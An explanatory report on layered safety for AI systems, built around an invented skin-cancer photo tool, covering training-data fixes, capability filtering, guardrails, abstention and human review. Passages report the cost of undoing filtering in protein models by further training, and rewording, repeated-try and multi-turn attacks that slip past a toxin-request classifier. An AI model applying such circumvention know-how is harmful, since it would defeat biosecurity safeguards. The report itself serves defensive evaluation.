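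*Filtering* removes examples that teach the model something unwanted. For the skin-photo tool, this might mean deleting photographs whose labels nobody can confirm. The company should check whose photographs it would be deleting. If clinics with many dark-skinned patients send fewer biopsies to the laboratory, keeping only biopsy-confirmed photographs would worsen the shortage the company is trying to fix.

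### Evidence from skin-image classifiers

Work on this problem usually starts from a study by Daneshjou and colleagues. They assembled the Diverse Dermatology Images, a public set with confirmed diagnoses and a deliberate range of skin tones, and ran leading skin-disease models on it. The final version, from 2022, had 656 images. The models' AUC was 27–36% lower than in their original tests. (AUC is the probability that a model ranks a randomly chosen malignant lesion above a randomly chosen harmless one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.) The models did worse on dark skin and on uncommon diseases, as did dermatologists who judged the images by eye. Training the models further on these images closed the gap in performance between light and dark skin.

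That last result is the best evidence that a dataset fix can work for this hazard. But it comes from one small collection, and later research has mostly measured the gap again instead of testing the fix.

In *Predictive Representativity* (2025), ResNet50, a standard image-recognition network, missed 21% of malignant lesions on darker skin and 11% on lighter skin. The difference was not statistically significant (*p* = 0.095), because chance would produce a gap at least this wide about one time in ten if the network were equally good on both. In *Adapting Large Language Models to Mitigate Skin Tone Biases* (2025), the diagnostic accuracy of SkinGPT-4, a language model for dermatology, differed by 0.10 between the lightest and darkest skin, based on one dermatologist's ratings.

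Tests of general-purpose chatbots have produced more dramatic results, but from very few images. *Exploring the Diagnostic Capability of Artificial Intelligence in Dermatology*, a review, cites a test in which ChatGPT-4o detected 100% of melanomas on skin types I–II (95% confidence interval 57–100%), 29% on types III–IV (8–64%) and 43% on types V–VI (16–75%). Intervals this wide would be expected from five to seven melanomas per group, so the test is too small to show whether the chatbot does better on the darkest skin than on medium skin, as the raw percentages suggest.

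*Diagnostic Accuracy of Artificial Intelligence Applications on a Diverse Skin Image Set* tested four applications on 34 images from each of three skin-type groups. The applications named the wrong disease in 75% of cases on the lightest skin, 78% on medium skin and 82% on the darkest. This pattern did not hold when they judged whether a lesion was malignant, a simpler question and closer to the one the skin-photo tool has to answer. They caught 46.6% of malignant lesions on average but only 42.7% on the lightest skin, and the differences between groups were not significant. Balanced data alone is unlikely to fix an application that misses more than half of all cancers.

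Pooling many studies gives a steadier estimate. *Equity and Generalizability of Artificial Intelligence for Skin-Lesion Diagnosis*, a meta-analysis, reports an AUC 0.07 lower for darker skin than for lighter skin. It attributes the gap to unbalanced training data, which is plausible, but a pooled gap can't show whether the cause is too few images of darker skin, wrong labels or poor photographs.

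The best way to balance the data is less settled than the need to balance it. King (2025), in *The Impact of Skin Tone Label Granularity on the Performance and Fairness*, trained some models on a single range of skin types and others on a balanced mixture. With three ranges (I–II, III–IV and V–VI), the specialised models generally did better than the mixed one. Merging the two lighter ranges could make performance worse. The skin-photo company might therefore do better with a separate model for dark skin than with one model for everyone, if it can find enough photographs of dark skin.

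### Retraining the skin-photo tool

In the invented example, the company buys photographs of melanomas and harmless moles on dark skin from several hospitals, adds them to the training data and retrains the model. Its test set matches one year of use, with 10,000 photographs from patients with dark skin, 50 of which show melanoma. The old model misses 15 of the 50 melanomas and the new one misses 6.

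That is a large improvement, but 6 misses is still one more than the limit allows. The test contained only 50 melanomas, so the measured miss rate of 12% is an uncertain estimate of the true rate. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 6% to 24%, or 3 to 12 misses per 50 melanomas. The company should also train the model several times from different random starting points, because two models trained on the same data can differ by a few cases, which is enough to change whether the model meets the limit.

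The company has to look at false alarms before crediting the new photographs with the improvement. Any model can miss fewer melanomas if it refers more people. Suppose the old model referred 500 of the 9,950 harmless lesions and the new one refers 2,000. Much of the improvement might then come from referring more people, which the company could have done without retraining by lowering the score at which the old model refers a patient. A fair comparison sets both models to refer the same number of patients and then counts each model's misses.

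The result also doesn't explain the remaining 6 misses. Some of those photographs may be too blurred for any model, and others may show a type of melanoma that the training set labels wrongly. The test covers only the tool's answers, not how doctors respond to them. If doctors trust the better tool more, they will follow a larger share of its 6 wrong answers than they did of the earlier 15.

Testing on 50 melanomas on dark skin also doesn't measure results for patients with light skin, which may have changed too. *Artificial Intelligence in the Non-Invasive Detection of Melanoma* mentions a model trained mainly on East Asian skin that did poorly on White American patients. A small loss in a large group can cancel the gain from retraining. If patients with light skin had 900 melanomas a year, a rise of one percentage point in their miss rate would mean 9 more misses, as many as the retraining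 prevented.

*Automated Skin Lesion and Cancer Detection Using Computer Vision* recommends reporting missed cancers and false alarms separately for each skin type. The company should also report them by age, body site and camera type, and decide beforehand how much worse the results for any group may get. With enough subgroups, one will look worse by chance, and if the company sets the limit after seeing the results, it will tend to excuse the decline.

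The biggest unknown is how well the model will work in new clinics. The hospitals that sold the photographs may have good cameras and trained photographers, while a family doctor would use a phone. In a well-known competition for skin-image software, the best entry's balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on each diagnosis) fell from 82.0% on familiar images to 58.8% on a set chosen to reflect clinical variety, according to *Dermoscopy at an Inflection Point*. The meta-analysis on equity also found the highest AUC in specialist settings and the lowest with smartphones. If all the test photographs came from the same hospitals as the training photographs, 6 misses is probably too optimistic. Leaving one or two hospitals out of the training data and testing only on their photographs would give a more realistic figure.

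### Filtering out a capability

The skin-photo tool lacks data it needs. Other systems have the reverse problem and learn an ability from their data that their developers don't want them to have. Developers of language models and biological models often respond by filtering the training data.

A protein language model learns from chains of amino acids much as a chatbot's model learns from text. During training, it learns to predict hidden amino acids in a protein. Biologists can use it to estimate, for example, whether a mutation will damage a protein. Because the same capability could help someone design a dangerous virus, the developers of some open models have left viral proteins out of the training data.

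In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) tested how well this works. They trained models of one design, ESM-2, from scratch at five sizes, from 8 million to 3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), including an unfiltered model at each size for comparison. The filters were nested, ranging from one that removed every viral protein and its close relatives to one that removed only proteins from viruses that infect humans.

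The filters worked as intended, especially in large models. As the unfiltered models grew from 8 million to 3 billion parameters, the correlation between their predictions and laboratory measurements of viral mutations rose by 0.196, compared with only 0.071 for models trained without viral proteins. For non-viral proteins, the correlation rose by about 0.23 in both kinds of model, so filtering barely affected performance elsewhere.

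The loss varied widely around the average, though. Retroviruses accounted for about 78% of the measured loss in language modelling at the largest size, and for some other virus families the loss in predicting mutations was close to zero. Anyone who relies on such a filter has to check the family they are worried about.

Maiwald and colleagues then tried to undo the filtering by training the models further on the removed proteins. The table shows how much computing a filtered model needed to predict hidden positions in a group of viral proteins as well as the unfiltered model of the same size. An exaFLOP is 10¹⁸ calculations. The price for the largest model comes from the study, and the other prices are based on the same rate.

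| Parameters | Computing to recover the ability | Approximate cost |
|---|---|---|
| 8 million and 35 million | Under 0.04 exaFLOPs | Under $0.15 |
| 150 million | 0.29–0.44 exaFLOPs | $1–1.50 |
| 650 million | 4.1–4.6 exaFLOPs | $14–15 |
| 3 billion | 14–24 exaFLOPs | $47–79 |

When the model grew 20-fold, from 150 million to 3 billion parameters, recovery took about 50 times the resources. If that trend continued, filtering might become a real obstacle in much larger models. At 3 billion parameters it is a weak one, because recovery took at most 1.4 billion tokens (here, amino acids), less than half a percent of the 315 billion in the original training.

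These prices don't include the work of finding the right sequences, though most of those sequences are public. They apply only if the attacker has a copy of the model, so a company that runs the model on its own servers and does not let customers train it further does not face this attack. The researchers trained each model only once. The prices are for restoring a model's skill with viral proteins, and the researchers did not measure how useful the model would be to someone who wants to cause harm.

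Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, studied the same approach in language models of 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters. Models of that size are too weak to have dangerous abilities worth measuring, so they used medical knowledge as a stand-in for the unwanted capability. They compared a document filter, which deletes any web page about medicine, with a token filter, which removes only the medical words and phrases and leaves the rest of the page for the model to learn from.

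At 1.8 billion parameters, the token-filtered model predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with 1/7,000 of the compute. For the document-filtered model, the equivalent fraction was about 1/30. The filtered models scored near chance on two sets of medical exam questions. They did slightly worse on biology, the most closely related subject, and not noticeably worse on other subjects.

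The filter depends on a classifier that identifies which words are medical. Even the best classifier disagreed with the reference labels 11% of the time, and when Rathi and Radford added random errors, a small increase in the error rate made filtering much less effective. Removing every doubtful word can make up for a poor classifier, but it also makes the model worse at everything else.

Both studies found that filtering removes more of the targeted ability as models grow, but they disagree about how its durability changes with size. The share of the original training needed to restore the ability rose with size in the protein models and fell in the language models. This may be partly because Maiwald and colleagues trained every size on the same amount of data, while Rathi and Radford gave larger models more, which makes any fixed amount of retraining a smaller share of the total.

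Rathi and Radford also tested *unlearning*, in which developers train a finished model to lose an ability, and found that filtering held up better. An attacker needed 13 times as much text to restore medical skill after token removal as after unlearning. They still advise against using filtering as the only safeguard, partly because the "Deep Ignorance" experiment on a larger language model had found that people could supply the missing knowledge in the prompt.

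This kind of filtering is mitigation under the definitions used for the skin-photo tool. It makes the unwanted ability weaker and more expensive to obtain, but the hazard remains for anyone with the data and $80.

### When a dataset fix weakens a later layer

Filtering the training data sometimes removes what a guardrail depends on, so adding a guardrail after filtering may help less than a company expects.

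The early evidence comes from research on toxic language, meaning insults, threats and obscenity. For *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data* (2023), Shayne Longpre and colleagues trained language models of 1.5 billion parameters on web text after removing documents above various toxicity scores. Models trained on more heavily filtered data produced less toxic text but were worse at recognising it, even after the researchers trained each model specifically for that task. An inverse filter, which removed the least toxic documents, produced the models that recognised toxicity best. The strictest filter also lowered average scores on unrelated questions by 2.7%, though some of that drop may be due to the smaller dataset, since the filter had discarded 39% of the data.

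If the makers of a chatbot plan to use the same model to screen users' messages for abuse, each step that makes the model's own language cleaner also makes it worse at detecting abuse.

Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, studied correction after training rather than recognition. They kept the amount of clean web text fixed and added posts from 4chan, an online forum notorious for abuse, up to 25% of the training data. They then applied various corrections to the trained models, which had about one billion parameters. The table shows toxicity scores from 0 to 100 on a standard set of prompts.

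| Later correction | Clean data only | 10% of data from 4chan |
|---|---|---|
| None | 41.4 | 49.5 |
| Instruction in the prompt to be respectful | 32.1 | 29.1 |
| Further training on good answers | 39.3 | 37.6 |
| Further training on preferred against rejected answers | 38.9 | 27.5 |
| Weak steering | 36.3 | 16.3 |
| Strong steering | 19.8 | 2.6 |

Steering means shifting the model's internal activity away from a pattern associated with toxicity while it generates text. It works badly if the model was trained on little toxic text, probably because the pattern for toxicity then overlaps with the patterns for other things. Training on more toxic examples makes the pattern more distinct, so developers can suppress it with less damage to the model's other abilities.

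Strong steering produced the most impressive number in the table, but it also made the model trained on toxic data noticeably worse at predicting ordinary text, more so than the clean model. Weak steering is the better compromise, since it cut toxicity by more than half compared with the clean model and barely worsened prediction. The benefit shrank when 4chan's share of the training data went above 10%, and Li and colleagues warn that other developers would have to find their own best amount.

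The first row matters most for anyone considering this method. Without a later correction, the toxic data made the model more toxic. The method therefore weakens one layer to strengthen another, and if the second layer fails or someone switches it off, users are worse off than if the developers had simply filtered out the toxic data.

Rathi and Radford trained their filtered models to decline medical questions and answer ordinary ones. The model whose training data had medical words removed declined medical questions twice as often as the unfiltered model, without declining noticeably more ordinary ones. This dataset fix strengthened the later layer, which seems at first to contradict the points above. But the model trained on document-filtered data refused ordinary questions nearly as often as medical ones.

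They attribute this to medicine having its own vocabulary. A model that has never learned those words can tell that a question is unfamiliar, which is enough for it to refuse. Toxic remarks use mostly everyday words, so a model needs examples to learn what makes them toxic. This explanation fits another of their results, that the filtered models could tell medical text from other text but struggled to tell neurology from infectious disease. Developers who want a chatbot to refuse one medical topic and discuss another carefully therefore have reason not to filter out both.

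All three studies used small models by today's standards, and two of them concern toxicity alone, so they don't justify a general rule for or against filtering. They do justify a change of plan in some cases:

- If a later layer needs the model itself to recognise the unwanted material, the makers should keep some of that material in the training data, or at least compare a filtered and an unfiltered model with the later layer switched on.
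- If a separate model does the checking, the makers can filter the main model's data and use the removed examples to train the checker.
- If outsiders can download the model, they can also remove any guardrail around it. Filtering is then worth more, even at some cost to the later layers, because its effect stays in the model until someone pays to reverse it.

A dataset fix can also reduce a guardrail's value without damaging it, when retraining corrects the same cases that the guardrail would have caught.

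The skin-photo company faces a small version of this choice with its blurred photographs. Deleting them would give the model cleaner training examples. But *Dermoscopy at an Inflection Point* warns that a system that cannot recognise an unfamiliar input may give a confident answer when deferring to a doctor would be safer, and a model trained only on sharp photographs might do this with a blurred one. The company therefore keeps the blurred photographs, has its staff mark them as blurred, and saves some to build a check that will reject such photographs before they reach the model.

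## Adding guardrails around the model

A blur check can prevent only some of the missed melanomas, but guardrails can act at several other points between the doctor's camera and the patient's referral. The table lists the main kinds in the order they apply to a photograph.

| Guardrail | What it measures | What happens when it triggers | Failures it cannot detect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input quality check | Focus, lighting and framing | The doctor takes another photograph | A sharp photograph of a melanoma that the model never learned to recognise |
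| Detection of unfamiliar inputs | How much the photograph differs from the training data | The patient goes to a dermatologist | A familiar-looking melanoma that the model learned under a wrong label |
| Input classifier | Whether the input belongs to a category that the makers have ruled out | The system refuses or redirects the request | A forbidden input that looks like a permitted one |
| Abstention | How uncertain the model is | The tool withholds its answer and a person decides | A confident wrong answer |
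| Output rule | Whether the answer breaks a fixed rule | The software blocks or changes the answer | A wrong answer that breaks no rule |
| Human review | The reviewer's own judgement of the case | The reviewer overrules the tool | A melanoma that the reviewer also fails to recognise |
| Safe fallback | Whether part of the system has crashed or stalled | The system switches to a safe default | A model that runs normally and is wrong |

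### Checking the photograph

Quality checks matter because inputs from the same patient can vary widely. *Artificial Intelligence for Thyroid Nodule Diagnosis*, a review, describes an experiment in which 20 operators scanned the same five patients with ultrasound. The AI's accuracy ranged from 40% to 100% depending on the operator. With only five patients, chance probably widened that range, but the probe's pressure and angle can change the image the model receives.

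A blur check can measure how sharply brightness changes between neighbouring pixels and reject a photograph when the changes are too gentle. A dark mole on dark skin may produce gentler changes than the same mole on light skin. If the company set the limit using photographs of light skin, the check could reject sharp photographs of patients with dark skin, whom it is meant to protect.

Poor pictures are common in practice. In *Real-world diagnostic performance of artificial intelligence in skin cancer screening*, Earnshaw, Cheung and colleagues (2026) followed the first three months of an AI tool called DERM at one hospital trust in north-west England. Of 1,230 suspicious lesions, 208 (17%) had images that the software could not analyse, so a dermatologist reviewed them instead. The service also excluded some lesions from the start, including those on the palms and soles. Excluding these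 is prudent if a model was trained on few of them, but melanoma on dark skin appears unusually often in these places. The same exclusion in the skin-photo tool would remove many of the cases its makers most want to catch.

To detect unfamiliar inputs, the company can measure how far a photograph lies from its nearest neighbours in the training data, using the model's internal numerical summary of each picture. It can also use *entropy*, a measure of how undecided a prediction is. If the model gives a probability *p* that a lesion is melanoma, the entropy is:

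*H* = −*p* ln *p* − (1 − *p*) ln(1 − *p*)

The entropy of a two-class prediction peaks at about 0.69 when the probability *p* of one class is 0.5 and falls to 0.06 when *p* is 0.99. *A Unified Information Bottleneck Framework for Multimodal Biomedical Machine Learning* reports a test on non-image breast cancer data. The researchers trained a model on four subtypes and then gave it cases of a fifth. Average entropy was 0.271 on the unseen subtype and 0.133 on familiar cases. It is encouraging that the average was about twice as high on the unseen subtype, but this doesn't show how many unfamiliar cases still got a confident prediction.

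### Setting the threshold

In the invented example, the company combines unfamiliarity and uncertainty into one score and sends every patient whose photograph scores above a threshold to a dermatologist. With the original model, this check sends 800 of the 10,000 patients and catches 12 of the 15 melanomas the model missed. The tool would have returned "do not refer" for all 800, so the check adds about 67 reviews for each cancer it catches.

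Two rates describe such a check. Here, a photograph counts as "dangerous" if it shows a melanoma but the tool returns "do not refer". Every other photograph counts as harmless.

Sensitivity = dangerous cases flagged / all dangerous cases = 12 / 15 = 80%

False-positive rate = harmless cases flagged / all harmless cases = 788 / 9,985 = 7.9%

Lowering the threshold raises both rates. Suppose the company tries two other settings:

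| Threshold | Photographs flagged | Misses caught | Sensitivity | False-positive rate | Extra reviews per additional cancer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 300 | 8 of 15 | 53% | 2.9% | 38 |
| Medium (chosen) | 800 | 12 of 15 | 80% | 7.9% | 125 |
| Low | 2,400 | 14 of 15 | 93% | 23.9% | 800 |

The number of reviews needed to find each additional cancer rises quickly as the threshold drops, which the average of 67 reviews per cancer doesn't show. Lowering the threshold from high to medium finds four more cancers for 500 more reviews, while lowering it from medium to low finds two more for another 1,600. The high threshold would leave 7 missed melanomas, over the company's limit of 5, and the medium one would leave 3 if dermatologists recognise every melanoma they see.

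The check is far better than chance, since 800 photographs picked at random would include only about one of the 15 misses. But 15 misses are too few to measure its sensitivity precisely. Catching 12 of them is consistent with a true sensitivity of about 55% to 93%, and at 55% about 7 of the 15 melanomas would still be missed. The company should also choose the threshold on one set of photographs and measure the two rates on another, because a threshold tuned to one set will perform better on that set than on others.

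### Classifying requests before a model answers

The skin-photo tool has little need for a classifier that detects forbidden requests, because family doctors have no reason to trick it. Chatbots need one because some users want help with something dangerous.

Quan, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *A Blind Spot in Alignment*, built a classifier called BioSafe-Guard to stop people from using language models to design toxins. They started with a 340-million-parameter model already trained on biomedical articles, then trained it on 600 requests for protein designs, half for toxins and half for harmless proteins. The classifier gives each new request a score between 0 and 1, and the system refuses any request that scores above 0.5. They checked requests instead of answers because predicting whether each generated protein would fold and be toxic takes too much computing for real-time use.

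In testing, the classifier blocked 624 of 631 toxin requests (98.9%) that were not in the training data. It also refused 3 of 300 harmless requests. Without the classifier, the share of toxin requests that produced a plausible, apparently toxic protein ranged from 0% to 50.7% across 32 language models. Adding it kept that share at or below 0.5% for every model.

BioSafe-Guard receives only the request, so it blocks the same 624 requests whichever model it is paired with. The results from all 32 models therefore amount to one test of the classifier. The models differ only in how they answer the 7 requests that get through.

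Lowering the classifier's threshold from 0.5 to 0.1 would have caught only two of those 7, because the other five scored below 0.02. All 7 concerned toxins that have ordinary uses in fields such as medicine and agriculture. Quan and colleagues expect any classifier that sees only the text of a request to have the same difficulty with such requests.

A similar classifier, trained for comparison on the same 600 requests but starting from a model without biomedical training, blocked 97.5% of the toxin requests and refused only 0.7% of the harmless protein requests. It looked about as good as BioSafe-Guard on these requests. But when it was placed in front of Google's Gemini 3 Flash, the system's score on a biology exam fell from 94.0% to 55.5% because the classifier refused so many ordinary biology questions. With BioSafe-Guard, the score was 93.2%. A developer who measured false alarms only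 on protein requests would have missed this difference.

The 98.9% figure probably overstates how well BioSafe-Guard would do against real attackers. The training and test requests came from the same protein database, and most of the test requests follow a single English template. The classifier could therefore benefit from similar wording, even though keeping the two sets separate prevents memorisation. When the researchers disguised 50 of the requests, the classifier caught at least 96% under two kinds of rewording, 92% under a third and 80% under a fourth. Attackers can also try repeatedly. If each disguised request had an independent 8% chance of getting through, an attacker would have a better-than-even chance of succeeding within nine attempts.

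In 90 conversations that spread the request over several messages, the classifier caught 51% at the first message and 98% by the third. The researchers used software to predict toxicity and did not make any of the proteins, so the 0.5% is a rate of predicted harm.

### Abstaining when the model is uncertain

A model abstains when it withholds an answer that it is likely to get wrong. *Rethinking Uncertainty in Segmentation* (2026) cites work by Chow from 1970 as an early version of this "reject option". Abstaining more often reduces *coverage*, the share of cases the model answers, but the model usually makes fewer mistakes on the cases it does answer.

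Many products never abstain. In *Patients' and Physicians' Perceptions of AI Integration in Prostate Cancer Diagnosis*, a radiologist complained that the software always provides an answer. A simple remedy is to flag mid-range scores, and *Thyroid nodule and lymph node metastasis assessment from ultrasound images* gives the example of probabilities between 0.4 and 0.6. This would not flag a melanoma that the skin-photo tool gave a probability of 0.05.

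One of the larger tests of abstention comes from breast screening. According to *AI Hybrid Strategy Improves Mammogram Interpretation* (2025), a press release from the Radiological Society of North America, Dutch researchers applied abstention to 41,469 past mammogram examinations. They used half of the data to set thresholds and the other half to test them. If the AI was certain, it alone decided whether to recall the woman for more tests. Otherwise, two radiologists read the mammogram as usual.

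With the AI deciding 38% of cases, the combined system detected 6.6 cancers per 1,000 examinations, compared with 6.7 for standard double reading, and recalled 23.6 women per 1,000 instead of 23.9. The AI was more accurate on cases where its certainty was high, with an AUC of 0.96 compared with 0.87 on uncertain cases. But it classified one mammogram as normal with high certainty even though radiologists had found a cancer there during the original screening. No abstention threshold based on that certainty score could catch such a case without sending many more mammograms to the radiologists.

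*Adaptive geometric-attention network for two-stage lung nodule segmentation and malignancy classification* describes a simulated workflow with a stricter rule. The system accepted a benign result without review only if the estimated probability of cancer was below 15% and the model's uncertainty was low. It accepted 38.8% of cases this way, with a missed-cancer rate of 0.3%. Across all cases, the share of cancers missed fell from 5.7% to 2.8%. Requiring both conditions would suit the skin-photo tool, where wrongly clearing a patient is much worse than referring one unnecessarily.

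Accuracy can overstate how well abstention works. In *Uncertainty-Aware Prediction Across Endoscopic Domains*, a model for images of the gut kept the 25% of cases it was most confident about and deferred the rest. When the test images differed in resolution from the training images, accuracy on the retained cases was 85.2%, up from 68.3% with no deferral. Sensitivity rose only from 46.1% to 61.1%, so the model still missed 39% of the abnormal cases it kept. When the researchers split the images at random, so that training and test images were alike, the model classified all of the retained cases correctly. A company that tested only on images like its training data would therefore not see these errors.

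Simulations of this kind usually assume that doctors who get no AI answer decide as they would if the AI did not exist. *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2025) tested this assumption with 259 US clinicians. Each clinician treated nine written cases of acute respiratory failure, the first three without AI. For the other six, the researchers randomly assigned clinicians to see either all of the AI's predictions or a version that hid the potentially harmful ones and told the clinician that the model "defers to you". The table covers only the diagnoses for which the AI's prediction was wrong or otherwise marked for hiding.

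| | Correct treatment decisions | Needed treatments missed | Unneeded treatments given |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 62% | 31% | 40% |
| AI predictions shown | 50% | 41% | 55% |
| AI predictions hidden | 55% | 42% | 41% |

Hiding the predictions eliminated the extra unneeded treatments but did not reduce the extra missed treatments. Jabbour and colleagues suggest that clinicians may have taken the lack of an AI prediction for a disease as a sign that the patient did not have it. Missed treatments rose mainly among clinicians who had never used such a tool, although the study was too small to compare them reliably with clinicians who had.

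The result may not fully apply to the skin-photo tool, which gives only one answer. The clinicians in the study still saw the AI's predictions for other diseases, which could have drawn their attention away from the disease whose prediction was hidden. But missed disease is the error the company wants to prevent. When the model is uncertain about a photograph, a dermatologist should therefore review it by default, because a blank screen might reassure the family doctor.

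### Rules on outputs

An output rule is ordinary code that checks an answer before anyone sees or acts on it. The SE-ML engineering guide *Apply Layered Guardrails to ML System Behaviour* recommends checking that outputs have the expected format and range, and enforcing policies that developers cannot trust the model to follow.

For the skin-photo tool, the company could write a rule that returns "refer" whenever the doctor records that a mole has bled or changed shape, whatever the model's answer. Engineers can test every branch of such a rule, which is why the York ranking puts this kind of control first. The rule won't catch a melanoma that has not visibly changed, or one whose change the doctor forgets to record.

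Guardrails matter more when a system can act on its own. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (Qi, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes permission gates, which control the actions a language-model agent may take, and sandboxes, which confine its software to a closed environment. For example, an agent might need a person's approval before it sends an email, but this gate would not stop a harmful email that the person approved without reading.

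### Human review and its failure rate

Human reviewers can miss errors too, though makers often assume they catch them all. In the skin-photo example, if dermatologists recognise a share *s* of the 12 melanomas that the check sends them, the number missed is 15 − 12*s*. To meet the limit of 5, *s* must be at least 83%.

In the study of DERM, dermatologists listed cancer as their leading diagnosis for 88.5% of biopsy-confirmed cancers. At that rate, the skin-photo tool and its reviewers would miss 4.4 melanomas a year. The comparison is rough because the dermatologists had already suspected the lesions when they ordered the biopsies, and the figure excludes cancers they never biopsied.

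The AI's sensitivity on the same lesions was higher, at 95.3%, but human review still found cancers it had missed. Dermatologists re-examined 311 cases in which the AI had suggested a diagnosis and found four cancers among those it had classified as benign, or about one per 78 reviews. This is close to the 67 reviews per cancer in the invented example. None of the four was a melanoma. Only four of the 1,230 lesions belonged to patients recorded as African, so the study provides almost no evidence about dark skin. It does show that a reviewer who is no better than the AI overall can still add protection if the two make different mistakes.

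They stop making different mistakes if the reviewer follows the AI. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The first 10 suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. The proportion of mammograms that the radiologists rated correctly depended on the suggestion:

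| Experience | Correct suggestion | Wrong suggestion |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

These numbers are alarming, but the researchers invented the suggestions and made nearly a third of the later ones wrong, which could bias the result in either direction. Frequent errors give readers more chances to become suspicious, so the errors of a product that is rarely wrong might mislead them even more often.

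Telling people to be careful may not be enough. *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting* cites research on chest X-rays in which clinicians followed wrong advice even after being told the system was unreliable. In *Clinicians' Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes*, a pilot study of mostly nurses, participants trusted incorrect recommendations less but still accepted half of them. The same paper contrasts this with a 2025 study of 223 dermatologists, who relied little on AI advice and followed correct advice more than incorrect advice. Specialists in their own field may be harder to mislead, which is a reason to have a dermatologist rather than a second family doctor review the flagged photographs.

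In *Exploring the Views of Dermatologists, General Practitioners, and Melanographers*, even some experienced clinicians said they used AI as a second opinion on lesions they were unsure about. If the skin-photo check sends a hard case to a dermatologist who then looks up the tool's answer, the case goes back to the model that was uncertain about it.

The reviewer therefore needs three things from the company:

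- **Time.** At 10 minutes each, 800 reviews take about 133 hours a year. If the company pays for only 30 hours, the reviewers have just over two minutes per case.
- **Information.** The dermatologist needs the photograph, the patient's history and the reason for the flag, and should record a judgement before seeing the tool's answer. The thyroid review recommends recording the clinician's first decision, the AI's result and the final decision, so that auditors can count how often the AI turned a right answer into a wrong one. It also warns that a plausible heatmap, a picture highlighting the areas that supposedly influenced the AI, does not prevent over-reliance.
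- **Authority.** The dermatologist must be able to order a biopsy against the tool's advice without asking a manager whose target is fewer referrals. If overruling the tool requires a written justification and agreeing with it takes one click, tired reviewers will tend to agree.

### A safe fallback

A fallback is what the system does when it cannot complete its normal process. SE-ML recommends a time limit on every call to a model and a "circuit breaker", which stops further calls once the error rate passes a set level.

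The company must then choose a safe default. For the skin-photo tool, the default should be a message that no assessment has taken place and that the doctor should follow the usual referral rules. This is better than "do not refer", which is unsafe, or "refer", which is safe for one patient but during a long breakdown could send hundreds of people to clinics that cannot see them. Doctors working alone still miss 10 of 50 melanomas, so the company should limit how long the tool stays in this state.

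### Risks that guardrails create

*Delay* is the most obvious drawback. Of the 800 patients whom the check sends to a dermatologist, 788 do not have a melanoma that the tool missed. They wait for a review they did not need, and may make other patients wait longer.

*Refusing legitimate use* is the equivalent problem for language models. In the BioSafe-Guard tests, two general-purpose guardrails, Meta's Llama Guard 3 and Google's ShieldGemma, refused 11.3% and 9.3% of harmless protein requests. BioSafe-Guard refused 1%, which could still be a lot. If a service received 100,000 protein requests a year and 10 were for toxins, a guardrail with BioSafe-Guard's error rates would stop nearly all of the 10, along with about 1,000 legitimate requests.

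*Alarm fatigue* means people start ignoring warnings after too many false ones. Only 1.5% of the flagged photographs in the skin-photo example show a missed melanoma, so a dermatologist may look at 60 or more harmless lesions in a row and start to expect the next to be harmless. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, a review of 57 studies, found that dismissed alerts were one sign of clinicians relying too little on AI. It also found 10 studies that described over-reliance and related biases. The company could mix photographs of known melanomas into the queue to check whether reviewers are still paying attention.

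*Unequal burdens* are harder to avoid, because models tend to be less certain about groups that are rare in their training data. *Unequal Uncertainty* (2025) warns that abstention can therefore widen existing gaps between groups. In the Dutch breast-screening study, younger women with dense breasts were more likely to get an uncertain result. A skin-photo tool trained mostly on light skin would probably send dark-skinned patients for review more often, so the group the guardrail protects would also have to wait most often.

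This does not always happen. *Knowing When to Defer* (2025) tested software that predicts whether students will answer questions correctly and passes its least certain 20% of predictions to a teacher. The software passed on between 16% and 23% of predictions for each ability quartile, with the lowest rate for the weakest students. Because the four groups are equal in size, the result is only mildly reassuring about a group that is scarce in the data.

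*Towards Provably Fair Machine Learning* (2026) proposes abstaining only when the data contain enough evidence to reject both possible answers, to avoid penalising small groups for their size. That would be the wrong fix for the skin-photo tool, because the company has few photographs of melanoma on dark skin, and this lack of evidence is the reason to ask a dermatologist. A rule that abstained less often for such patients would spare them some waiting but miss more cancers.

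The company can instead make each review less of a burden. In the DERM study, dermatologists reviewed the 311 cases remotely, discharged 231 and asked only 80 patients to come in. At the same rate, the skin-photo tool's 800 flagged photographs would lead to about 206 appointments. Remote review can also miss cancers, and nobody biopsied the 231 discharged lesions to check.

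## Calculating what the layers achieve together

Retraining alone cuts the tool's misses from 15 a year to 6, and sending doubtful photographs to a dermatologist alone cuts them to 3. Using both should presumably leave fewer than 3, but makers of layered systems rarely calculate the combined figure. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) similarly reports that layers are always recommended without any statement of how much each one helps.

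### The product rule

Of the 15 melanomas, retraining fails on 6 (40%) and the guardrail on 3 (20%). If the guardrail works equally well on every kind of melanoma, including those the retrained model still misses, it fails on 20% of those 6, which leaves 1.2 missed melanomas a year.

This is the product rule. If layer A fails with probability *a*, layer B fails with probability *b*, and a failure of A makes a failure of B neither more nor less likely, then:

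P(A and B both fail) = *a* × *b*

For the skin-photo tool, 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.08, and 8% of 15 is 1.2. Each further independent layer adds another factor, so the result shrinks fast. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* gives the example of ten layers that each fail 10% of the time. If the layers are independent, all ten fail together once in ten billion times. If they always fail on the same occasions, they fail together 10% of the time, and nine of the ten are useless. Testing the layers one at a time can't distinguish these cases, because each layer fails 10% of the time in both.

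### When one failure makes another more likely

The product rule is a special case of a rule that works whether or not the layers are independent:

P(A and B both fail) = P(A fails) × P(B fails | A fails)

The vertical bar means "given that". A third layer adds the factor P(C fails | A and B fail). Companies often don't know these conditional probabilities, because they test a guardrail on all the original failures rather than only on those that remain after the other layer is applied.

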